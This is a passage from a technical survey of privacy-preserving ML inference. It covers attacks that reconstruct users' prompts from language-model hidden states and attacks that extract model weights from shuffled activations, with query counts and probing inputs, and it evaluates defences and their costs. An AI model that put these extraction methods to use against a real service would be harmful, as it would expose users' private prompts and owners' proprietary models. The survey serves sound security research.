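Every prompt had a unique answer, but the fastest version missed it in nearly two-thirds of cases, and it recovered only 10% of prompts on sentences from Wikipedia. Much of the improvement came from checking more candidates, and 10,000 candidates is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the gradual adjustment narrowed the search but did not replace it. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was much faster, at 0.65 seconds per token. This result independently confirms that SIPIT works, at least on short prompts and a small model.

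The method recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its failures involved common function words. A prompt with a few missing function words would still reveal its subject. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because a wrong token produces a state that differs from the target and disrupts later matches. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

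### Adding noise

Because the attack depends on recognising hidden states, Thomas and colleagues tried to make them harder to recognise by adding random noise to the embeddings, putting a random embedding in front of the prompt, or quantising the model. The table shows ROUGE-L scores (from 0 to 1) for the text recovered at whichever of six layers was easiest to attack. The last column compares Gemma's performance on LiveBench, a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics, with its normal score.

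| Protection | Unshuffled | Entries and tokens shuffled | LiveBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding in front | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

The scores just above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Without shuffling, none of these measures hid the prompt, not even enough noise to make the model nearly useless. Quantisation did not do much better, even though it is an exception to the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. A model that can produce collisions may still produce too few to confuse an attacker.

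Shuffling with a small amount of noise looks much better, since it nearly stopped the attack with no measurable drawback. But Thomas and colleagues warn that a stronger version of the attack might still succeed. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on noise as well as shuffling. A score of 0.07 against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, just as 6.4% was for Centaur.

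*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) found a similar trade-off when adding noise to hidden states. With small amounts of noise, an attacker still identified 65–89% of the tokens. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10–33 to 903–4,222. The paper instead proposes small trained modules that alter the hidden states. On three datasets, these reduced the attacker's accuracy from 85–95% to about 51%, which may still be enough to understand much of a prompt. Perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 11.9 on the legal texts, but nearly tripled on another dataset.

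The token-by-token attack has become a standard test for newer defences. *OSNIP* (2026), for example, includes it in tests on everyday instructions and science questions. Belikov and Fedotov's defence uses trusted hardware to mix the vectors of different tokens with a new random matrix for each batch.

### Splitting the prompt between machines

In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues propose a defence of the same name that gives each machine the hidden states of only some tokens. Most operations in a Transformer treat each token separately, so different machines can do them for different tokens. Attention compares tokens, so additional machines each compute it for part of the prompt and return partial results. The output is the same as the ordinary model's.

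Suppose an adversary has the hidden states of only tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8. The adversary knows the first two tokens, but to check a guess against the seventh state, they have to guess tokens 3 to 7 together. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>27</sup> combinations, and testing a billion per second could take 30 billion years.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the seventh state still almost surely determines all seven tokens, so Cascade relies entirely on the difficulty of the search. The 10<sup>27</sup> figure is a worst case for the attacker, who could try likely combinations first, as Thomas and colleagues did in the original attack. Larger gaps make the search harder. If eight machines take turns receiving runs of eight tokens, each has to guess 57 tokens at once.

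An attacker can also train a model to fill in the missing tokens instead of searching for them. Thomas and colleagues tested this on hidden states from layer 1. When four machines received single tokens in turn, the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.70. With runs of eight tokens, the score fell to 0.22 for eight machines and 0.19 for twelve. The machines that handle attention see tokens from two parts of the prompt, so they divided the work of these machines further, which lowered the score for them to 0.24.

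These scores measure how well an attacker reconstructs the text overall, but each of the eight machines can read one-eighth of the tokens from the start, because it receives their embeddings and can look up which token each one represents. Giving each machine longer runs of consecutive tokens makes the gaps harder to fill but also reveals longer phrases, and eight consecutive tokens can contain a name and a diagnosis.

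Thomas and colleagues do not claim provable security for Cascade. Its privacy depends on the machines not sharing their data, because together they hold the whole prompt. The version with eight groups of tokens ran on 18 machines, so users would have to trust 18 operators not to collude, or trust one company not to combine the data from its own machines.

In return, Cascade is much faster than a fully cryptographic protocol. With eight groups, it processed a 128-token prompt on BERT-Large in 1.58 seconds and sent 0.2 GB of data. Puma, a system that works entirely on shares, took 73.72 seconds and sent 27 GB, while the unprotected model took 0.27 seconds. But Puma also protects the model's weights. Cascade's machines compute with the weights in plaintext, so it is suitable only when the model's owner is willing to reveal them.

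## Recovery of model weights by clients who see activations

Cascade is unsuitable for a company that sells predictions and wants to keep its model secret. Piva, Orlandi and colleagues give the example of remote medical diagnosis, where a provider sells access to a classifier over the web and does not want customers to learn how it works. In this setting, the customer is the curious party and the provider needs to keep the weights secret.

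Linear-only encryption puts those weights at risk because the client, as in PINFER, computes the non-linear functions on plaintext and so sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. In the small network from the first section, a client that enters (1, 0, 0) receives the pre-activations 2 and 1, which are the first weights of the two neurons. Two more queries give the other four weights, and an input of all zeros would give any biases. A client can therefore recover all the weights and biases of a layer with *d* inputs from *d* + 1 such queries, unless the server disguises its replies.

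### From random order to shuffling

Designers have known about this problem for almost twenty years. *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation* (Barni, Orlandi and Piva, 2006) offered two levels of protection, one for the weights alone and one that also covered the activation functions. The scheme in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) was designed to stop a user from learning the network's secrets by feeding fake data into any point of the protocol. According to *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014), the data owner computes every non-linear step in the 2007 scheme. This leaks information about the model, so the scheme includes safeguards such as a random order of execution.

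Xie and colleagues avoided the leak by replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials, which a server can compute under encryption. *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN* instead uses secret sharing and garbled circuits, so that clients learn nothing about the model beyond its predictions. To save time, other designers went back to giving the client plaintext. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 system that limited the number of queries and a 2019 system that used a Bayesian network, whose weights vary randomly. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a client that made enough queries could still extract the model. Later systems, including PermLLM, rely on shuffling.

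The approach also appears in commercial software. Zama's *Hybrid Large Language Models To Improve On-premise Deployments with Concrete ML* recommends protecting the weights with a hybrid mode, in which the customer's machine runs part of the model.

### Matching shuffled activations

Li and colleagues showed that the client can match the entries of two shuffled vectors whose values are nearly the same, so it does not need to guess the right order. The designers of these systems had relied on the huge number of possible orders to prevent such guessing.

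Suppose a layer has the pre-activations 7, −3 and 6. The client runs almost the same computation twice and receives (6.001, 7.000, −3.001) the first time and (−3.000, 6.002, 7.001) the second. It can easily match the numbers by value and put the second list in the same order as the first. It still does not know which neuron produced the 7, but it can compare each neuron's values across runs.

A client cannot change a prompt by a tiny amount, because prompts consist of whole tokens. But secure inference protocols based on secret sharing introduce tiny changes themselves. They store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed precision and have to cut off the extra digits after each multiplication. Common methods for doing this introduce a random error in the last digit, which is about 0.000004 at a common setting of 18 binary digits after the point. A client that sends the same prompt repeatedly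 therefore gets slightly different activations each time.

Once the client has matched a linear layer's inputs and outputs across enough runs, it can solve for the weights. It recovers them with the neurons in an unknown order, but this does not affect the output as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. In the small network, the last layer multiplies the two activations, 7 and 0, by 0.5 and 4, which gives 3.5. If the client swaps the two neurons and also swaps the last layer's weights, the output is 4 × 0 + 0.5 × 7, which is still 3.5.

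The runs have to be similar enough to match but different enough to give useful equations. Nearly identical runs give nearly identical equations, and solving these magnifies small numerical errors. Li and colleagues compensated by using 16 times as many queries as the model's largest layer dimension. They tested the method on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, and measured how well the copies predicted text using perplexity, where lower is better.

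| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest layer dimension | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Queries | 32,768 | about 49,000 |
| Perplexity of the original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Perplexity of the copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Perplexity of the copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

At 18-bit precision, they matched more than 99% of the entries correctly in the layers they examined. Across all the precisions they tried, the mean squared error of the matched activations was generally between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>. The L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the recovered and original weights was usually between 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−2</sup>. These small errors still made the copies noticeably worse than the originals, but after at most six minutes of fine-tuning, the copies performed nearly as well. Fine-tuning can lower perplexity by itself, so the final scores do not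 prove that the copies were almost identical to the originals.

Li and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost less than one dollar for either model at the prices of an ordinary commercial service. A provider would probably charge more for encrypted inference because it takes much more computation. Even at a hundred times the price, the attack would cost far less than training most commercial models.

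Model size is a more serious limitation, because the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow and both test models are tiny by current standards. The main results also assume that the client sees the input and output of every linear layer, but some systems, including PermLLM, keep the multiplications inside the attention step private. For that case, Li and colleagues recovered a combined form of two of the four attention matrices, with differences below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They left the other two, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, to future work, so they have not shown that a client can copy a complete model from PermLLM.

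PermLLM's unrestricted shuffling, which Thomas and colleagues did not break, offers less protection here. It mixes the entries of different tokens, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time, so each step has only one vector to shuffle.

### SAFHIRE and its privacy argument

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFHIRE, a linear-only system tested on image networks. The server shuffles the outputs of every layer except the last in a secret order, and undoes the shuffling when the activations come back. It leaves the last layer's outputs in order so that the client can read the prediction.

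Their client may send any input at every layer, and they accept that shuffling does not hide everything from it. In the first layer, the client can learn the values of the weights attached to each input, but not which neuron each weight belongs to. In later layers, they argue, it learns only a histogram of all the weights. They know of no attack that could rebuild a model from this information, and a client has no realistic chance of guessing the order of 512 neurons in ResNet-18.

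They support this with an argument from differential privacy. Suppose many people each add some noise to an answer before submitting it. If someone then shuffles the answers, an observer cannot tell who gave which one, so each person has more privacy than the noise alone would provide. In SAFHIRE, the small errors left by encryption serve as the noise and the server does the shuffling. Biswas and colleagues use a known theorem to calculate the gain. If each of a layer's *n* outputs is already ε₀-differentially private, the shuffled outputs together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

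ε ≤ ln(1 + ((*e*<sup>ε₀</sup> − 1)/(*e*<sup>ε₀</sup> + 1)) × (8√(*e*<sup>ε₀</sup> ln(4/δ))/√*n* + 8*e*<sup>ε₀</sup>/*n*)),

provided that ε₀ is not too large for the number of outputs. For example, if ε₀ is 1, δ is 10<sup>−6</sup> and the layer has 10,000 outputs, ε is at most about 0.21.

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that SAFHIRE cannot meet the theorem's condition while decrypting correctly. SAFHIRE's exact results are always multiples of a fixed step, and decryption works only if the noise is smaller than half a step. If the step is 1, a true value of 7 arrives as a number between 6.5 and 7.5, which the client rounds to 7, and a true value of 8 arrives as a number between 7.5 and 8.5. Differential privacy requires the two ranges to overlap, except for a small probability δ. Since they do not overlap at all, δ would have to be 1, and the guarantee would not limit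 what the client could learn.

Kim and Lee also argue that the theorem would protect the input rather than the model. Differential privacy for inputs means that an observer who sees the outputs of a fixed model cannot tell two similar inputs apart. But the observer in SAFHIRE is the client, who chose the input. To protect the model, the system would have to stop a client who sends the same queries to two models from telling them apart. A server that ignored its input and returned a list of its weights would satisfy differential privacy for inputs while revealing the whole model.

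### What rounding recovers

With the noise gone, only the shuffling is left. The client can sort the numbers it receives, which gives the same list whatever order the server used. For the small network, three queries with a single 1 would produce these lists:

| Input entry | Weights in the first and second neurons | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Second | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Third | 1, −4 | −4, 1 |

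The client does not know which weight in each list belongs to which neuron, so four different layers would fit, even if layers that differ only in the order of their neurons are counted as one. In later layers, the client also does not know which input each list belongs to. But it still gets a separate list for each input, which is more than the histogram that Biswas and colleagues expected.

A layer with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, including one for the biases. ResNet-20, a network with 21 linear layers and about 270,000 weights, takes 5,712 queries. Kim and Lee ran these queries through real encryption software and recovered every list without error. The result was the same when the server used a new order for every query. If the server also changes the order of a layer's inputs each time, the client will sometimes probe the same input twice. They estimate that the widest layer would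 then need up to about 5,400 queries instead of 577.

An earlier attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used only a network's final outputs, needed between about 370,000 and 3 million queries for networks with at most 100,000 weights. Seeing the intermediate values clearly makes the client's work easier, but the comparison is uneven because Carlini and colleagues recovered a working network, whereas Kim and Lee sort each list separately and so lose track of which weights belong to the same neuron.

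The lists are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell them all apart. They also fine-tuned five of the networks in three ways each and traced all 15 results to the right parent. A client could therefore find out which public model a company had built its product on.

Their evidence that the lists help copy a model is weaker. When they trained a new network to imitate the original's outputs, adding information from the lists raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. But the same kind of information from an unrelated network raised it to 74.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the secret weights.

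More noise would eventually hide the lists, but it also disrupts the network. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy on 200 images when Kim and Lee added noise after every convolutional layer.

| Noise, as a multiple of the limit for correct decryption | Models identified out of 20 | Predictions unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 10.6% | 10.1% |

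A client can also repeat each query and average the replies. At 1,000 times the limit, five repetitions reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

In a revision dated October 2026, Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that the outputs meet its condition, and that a guarantee for the weights would require further analysis, including of repeated queries. SAFHIRE now has two modes. In exact mode, only shuffling protects the weights. In noisy mode, the server also adds enough noise to meet the theorem's condition, which makes the predictions less accurate. Biswas and colleagues leave measuring this loss of accuracy to future work. They still maintain that shuffling prevents a client from reconstructing the model, and they do not discuss Kim and Lee's attack.

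### Clients that choose their inputs

Li and colleagues study a client that is honest-but-curious under the usual definition. It sends an ordinary prompt, carries out each step correctly and repeats the query thousands of times. They rule out tampering with the activations between layers because the protocol forbids it.

For most of its queries, the client in Kim and Lee's study is not honest-but-curious. After the first layer, the protocol requires the client to return the activations it has just computed, but in the attack it sends a vector with a single 1 instead. Only the 28 queries to ResNet-20's first layer follow the protocol, which lets the client choose its own input there. The other 5,684 do not. The attack is still a fair test of SAFHIRE, since Biswas and colleagues claim protection against a client that sends arbitrary inputs at every layer. But it does not show how much a client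 that followed the protocol would learn about the later layers.

The server cannot tell these clients from ordinary customers by what they send, because the encryption that protects a customer's prompt also hides that the customer has sent the same prompt 49,000 times. The server can count queries, and a low enough limit would leave the client with too few equations. For GPT-2's widest layer, the limit would have to be below 3,072 queries across all customers who might share their results, which is very restrictive for a commercial service. In SAFHIRE, even a single query with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere reveals a list of weights.

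A server could require a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that an encrypted value meets some condition without revealing the value. For example, the client could prove that it had applied ReLU correctly to the previous layer's outputs. Kim and Lee note that their result would not cover a system with such checks on queries, and that none of the systems they considered has them. The checks would not stop the attack by Li and colleagues, because it uses only valid prompts and activations.

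Li and colleagues suggest computing layer normalisation privately while leaving the other non-linear functions to the client. The client would then never see both the input and the output of the same linear layer. They say this would make it impossible to recover the weights, but they offer no proof or experiment. Protecting layer normalisation adds relatively little overhead because its most difficult step, a reciprocal square root, occurs only once per vector. The more established remedy is to hide all the intermediate values. Kim and Lee point to GAZELLE, DELPHI and CrypTFlow2, which do this but require the heavy communication that designers had hoped to avoid by shuffling.

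## Measured costs and limits of protections

Full protection hides every intermediate value, but it is slow, mainly because of the non-linear layers. Li and colleagues cite studies in which these layers account for 75% to 90% of fully protected Transformer inference, though they describe this as a share of the total time in one place and of the communication in another. They also say that existing systems run tens of times faster when they reveal activations to the client.

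Non-linear layers alone probably do not explain a speed-up that large, so the systems probably differ in other ways too. If these layers take 75% of inference time, eliminating that time makes inference 4 times as fast, and if they take 90%, 10 times as fast. They would have to take 95% for a 20-fold speed-up. But even a 4-fold speed-up is a strong incentive to reveal activations when a single prediction takes minutes.

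### Inference with every value hidden

Zhu and colleagues compared FESC with other systems that keep all intermediate values encrypted or secret-shared. The table shows some of their results for classifying a text on graphics processors (GPUs). AEGIS computes entirely under homomorphic encryption, and SHAFT and MPCFormer work entirely on shares. EncFormer, BumbleBee and FESC use encryption for matrix multiplications and shares for non-linear functions. The last row gives a figure for generating text, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*.

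| System | Model and number of weights | Tokens | GPUs | Minutes | Network and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncFormer | BERT-Base, 110 million | 128 | 1 | 2.2 | As in its original paper |
| SHAFT | BERT-Base, 110 million | 128 | 1 | 2.9 | Zhu and colleagues' standard setting |
| BumbleBee | BERT-Base, 110 million | 128 | 1 | 5.1 | As in its original paper |
| MPCFormer | BERT-Base, 110 million | 512 | 1 | 29.9 | Zhu and colleagues' standard setting |
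| AEGIS | BERT-Base, 110 million | 2,048 | 4 | 83.9 | No exchange during the computation |
| FESC | Mamba-Base, 84 million | 128 | 1 | 4.4 | Local network, 4.7 GB |
| FESC | Mamba-Base, 84 million | 2,048 | 1 | 77.3 | Local network, 73.8 GB |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B, 7 billion | 1 generated | not stated | about 8 | not stated |

The systems ran on different networks and processors, so small differences in their times mean little. All these models are tiny by current standards, yet most systems need minutes for a short paragraph. At 8 minutes per token, a 100-token answer from LLaMA-7B would take more than 13 hours. Without protection, Lin and colleagues' servers took about 19 milliseconds to generate a token with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights.

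Long texts require especially heavy computation in Transformers because attention compares every token with every other. FESC uses Mamba, a network that reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. When the text was made 16 times as long, the running time grew by a factor of 17.6 for FESC and 26.2 for AEGIS. Designers can therefore save time by changing the model instead of revealing its activations, though the model's owner must train a different kind of network.

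Sending FESC's 73.8 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 98 minutes, longer than the whole inference takes on a local network.

### Training with every value shared

Training repeats these computations for many records and adds the work of updating the weights. Miao, Shi and colleagues, in *Client-Aided Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, reduce this work by having the clients who supply the data help. Two servers hold shares of the records, the weights and all intermediate values, and combine their shares of the weights only when training ends. Each client knows its own record, so it can send the servers masked values that let them compute inner products with less work.

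Clients also help with non-linear functions. To apply ReLU, the servers need to use the sign of a pre-activation without learning it. Suppose one server's share is 37 and the other's is −30. The value is 7, which is positive because 37 is greater than 30. Computing the sign only requires comparing two numbers, one from each server, which the servers can do with fast symmetric cryptography if a client helps. The result stays split into shares.

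On a local network, this made training 6 to 1,047 times as fast as with SecureML for linear regression, and 5 to 723 times as fast for logistic regression. Neural network training was only 3.2 times as fast, probably because a client knows the inputs to the first layer but not to later ones. The guarantee covers one curious server or one curious client, but not a server and a client working together. Protecting against clients who cheat multiplied the resources needed by another 2.6 to 5.

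### Faster ways to hide a prompt

Several systems from 2026 are much faster than full cryptographic protection. Maverick and GELO keep hidden states inside trusted hardware and send disguised versions to an ordinary processor for the heavy multiplications. AloePri has the client disguise both the prompt and the model, while OSNIP has the client alter the prompt's embeddings. The table compares them with FESC.

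| System | What a curious server sees | Support for the privacy claim | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FESC | Ciphertexts and random-looking shares | Proof | 77 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Within 0.15 percentage points of the unprotected model overall |
| Maverick | Masked vectors | A standard cryptographic assumption | 19–27 ms per token on the trusted side | Perplexity changes by at most 0.04% on two Qwen models |
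| GELO | Random mixtures of hidden states | Tests against named attacks | 669 tokens per second instead of 3,679 | Same top-ranked next token 98.8% of the time |
| AloePri | A disguised model, prompt and answer | Tests, and a formal bound | 19.6 ms per token instead of 19.1 | Up to 3.5% lower on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and up to 7.3 percentage points lower on other models |
| OSNIP | Altered embeddings and the plaintext answer | Tests against named attacks | Under 1 ms extra per prompt | Average score at most 0.9 points lower |

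The four faster systems protect only the prompt and, in most cases, the answer from a server that knows the original model's weights. FESC also hides the weights from the client. Maverick is designed for models with public weights, and an AloePri client normally needs its own copy of the model, so neither suits a company that wants to keep its model secret from its customers.

### Masked work outside trusted hardware

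A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. It could run the whole model, but ordinary processors with this feature are much slower than GPUs. A common solution is to compute the non-linear functions inside the trusted hardware and send masked inputs to a GPU for the matrix multiplications.

Removing a mask requires the product of the mask and the weights, as in Slalom. To avoid computing this product from scratch each time, some systems create a small set of secret noise vectors at startup and combine them with new random coefficients for each mask. The resulting masks all lie in the same small subspace, much as in *Slalom at the Carnival*. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out this subspace. Its attacks recovered the secret permutations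 protecting one system's model and bypassed the checks that two others used to detect false results.

Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues, also uses products computed in advance but avoids this weakness by combining enough public vectors. Its privacy depends on an assumption about error-correcting codes that cryptographers have studied independently. On Qwen2.5-72B, Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as a similar system called MOSAIC. This comparison excludes the time Maverick spends preparing masks, whereas MOSAIC makes its masks during each request. MOSAIC also hides the model from the server. Maverick needs a round of messages for every multiplication, so its private mode is practical only over very fast connections, such as those within a data centre.

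Two other systems divide the work in the same way. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) adds a secret mask to the hidden states and removes its effect exactly, so the answers are identical to the unprotected model's. *SpliTEE* (2026) uses differentially private noise as the mask. The trusted hardware has the noise values and can remove their effect, so the answer need not lose accuracy as it does when noise stays in the result.

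GELO, by Belikov and Fedotov, mixes the hidden states of different tokens instead of adding a mask. Suppose a batch contains the states (2, 5, 1) and (4, 0, 3). The trusted hardware might send the GPU their sum, (6, 5, 4), and the first plus twice the second, (10, 5, 7). The GPU multiplies both by the weights (2, −1, 1) and returns 11 and 22. The hardware then computes twice the first result minus the second, which is 0, and the second minus the first, which is 11. These are the inner products of the original states with the weights. The hardware chooses a new mixture for every batch.

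Belikov and Fedotov base their security argument on the fact that infinitely many sets of hidden states could produce the same mixtures, though they acknowledge that this is not a cryptographic proof. An attacker can rule out many of these sets because real hidden states follow strong patterns. In the paper's sample from Llama 2, the vectors all had nearly the same length and varied mostly in about 123 of 4,096 dimensions.

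One test used standard methods for separating mixed signals to try to recover the original vectors. With little protection and batches of at least 256 tokens, the best 5% of the recovered vectors had a similarity of about 0.97 or more to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When random "shield" vectors were added, equal in number to 5% of the batch and ten times the usual length, 95% of the recovered vectors had a similarity below 0.28.

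The same shields did not hide which texts were in a batch. A trained network put 39% to 50% of its probability on the right texts, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The version that used embeddings from a Qwen model stayed at or above 26% in all twelve shield settings. A server could therefore often tell that a known document was in the batch, even if it could not read an unknown one.

Belikov and Fedotov also trained a network to recover individual hidden states. With somewhat weaker shields, the network did no better than guessing when the number and length of the texts varied, but it assigned up to 41% of its probability to the right states when every batch held four texts of 64 tokens. They conclude that mixing many texts is the main protection, so a service with few simultaneous users would be less private.

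In a small benchmark, GELO's mixing added 20% to 33% to the time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens. But a working prototype was 5.5 times slower than the unprotected model, mainly because of the time spent moving data between processors. Better engineering could reduce this slowdown. However, the trusted hardware still does most of the computation, because GELO offloads only some of the multiplications in the attention step, which make up at most a third of the model's matrix work per token.

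### Secret transformations of the prompt and model

AloePri, by Lin and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University, needs no trusted hardware. The client makes a secret table that replaces every token in the model's vocabulary with another, so "patient" might become "river". It rearranges the first and last layers of its copy of the model to match, adds noise to them, and disguises the remaining weights with secret matrices whose effects nearly cancel out. The server runs the disguised model on the disguised prompt and returns an answer that only the client can decode. Preparing a 671-billion-weight model took about eight hours, but the server could then use its normal software at almost full speed.

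A curious server that has the original model can compare the original weights with the disguised ones to work out the table. This attack recovered 4.8% of the tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 13.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 25% for Qwen3-14B, so the headline result of less than 5% does not apply to every model. It recovered less than 3% of personal details, such as names and addresses, on every model tested. When the noise in the first layer was half the recommended level, the attack recovered more than 30% of the tokens for Qwen2.5-14B.

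The table also works like a substitution cipher because it always gives the same token the same replacement. The server can count how often each replacement appears and compare the counts with token frequencies in ordinary text. When Lin and colleagues gave the attacker another part of the same medical dataset, the right token was among its top 100 guesses 16.5% of the time, compared with 1% when it had only general text. The counts become more reliable as the client sends more text, and changing the table requires preparing the model again.

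Lin and colleagues also prove a bound based on a variant of differential privacy. It assumes that the client first replaces some tokens at random, an optional step with its own privacy parameter ε₁. If ε₁ is not too large, disguising the model lowers the parameter to

ε = ε₁ − ε₁²/(4(*n* − 1)ε₂),

where *n* is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ depends on how large the weights are compared with the noise. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and noise about as large as the weights, (*n* − 1)ε₂ is at least 4 × 10<sup>10</sup>. If ε₁ is 10, the disguise then lowers it by less than a billionth. The formal guarantee comes almost entirely from the random replacement, so the case for the disguise itself rests on the attack tests.

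*OSNIP* leaves the server's model unchanged. A small network on the client's device alters each embedding according to a secret key. A trusted third party trains this network to change the embedding's direction without changing the model's predictions. The paper's theorem shows that suitable alterations exist under certain conditions, but it does not limit what a server can infer from the altered embeddings.

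In tests on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, searching for the most similar original embedding recovered no tokens. But the altered states become similar to the original ones again in later layers, which helps keep the answer accurate but also helps the server recognise them. A version of Thomas and colleagues' token-by-token attack identified between 13% and 50% of the tokens, depending on the model and layer. Excluding common function words, it identified 5% to 18%, which could still include a diagnosis or a name.

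The server also produces the answer in plaintext, and an answer about insulin doses reveals much of the question. Perplexity rose by 3% or less on the two Qwen models but by 31% on two smaller Llama models, a larger loss than the average benchmark scores suggest.

### Why attack tests are weaker than proofs

Testing a protection against attacks shows only that those particular attacks failed, whereas a security proof covers every efficient attack, including ones not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold. Lin and colleagues tested SGT, an earlier system that adds learned noise to embeddings, using their own implementation because the original code was not public. Searching for the nearest embedding recovered 11% of the tokens, but a trained inversion model recovered 98.6%. With only the first test, SGT would have seemed fairly safe. Shuffling also seemed safe until researchers designed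 attacks specifically for it.

An informal security argument may provide little assurance. ArrowCloak transforms a model's weights before the trusted hardware gives them to a GPU whose owner may be curious, and its designers argued informally that this was secure. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks this protection by exploiting patterns that remain in the transformed weights.

Provably secure protocols have more overhead because their messages must look equally random for every possible input. Suppose a server holds the masked value 7 − 50 = −43. To double the value, the server computes −86, and adding back twice the mask gives 14. But applying ReLU gives 0, and the mask alone isn't enough to recover 7 from this, since a value of 8 would also have given 0. The parties need an interactive protocol for ReLU, which is why non-linear layers account for so much of the overhead.

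Faster systems avoid this either by computing non-linear functions on plaintext inside trusted hardware, which requires the user to trust the manufacturer, or by using a disguise that passes through the function intact, as shuffling passes through ReLU. AloePri shuffles and scales values in its feed-forward layers for this reason. But a disguise that leaves the function working also preserves something about the original values, which an attacker can look for.

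### How long encrypted values stay hidden

A privacy proof that relies on encryption holds only while the encryption remains unbroken. Many vertical federated learning systems use Paillier encryption, whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor this product can decrypt every residual and gradient encrypted under that key. An honest-but-curious party may keep all the messages it receives, so it could store ciphertexts now and decrypt them years later, when factoring has become easier. Longer keys delay this but slow down every encrypted operation, and replacing a short key does not protect ciphertexts the party has already saved.

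No amount of computing power can extract a secret from one plain secret share, although a server could still learn the secret by later obtaining the other share. But most fast protocols also use encryption or other cryptographic tools to create masks or multiply shares, so their messages may become readable if those tools fail. Medical records can remain sensitive for a patient's whole life, so designers need to protect them with keys that will stay secure for decades.
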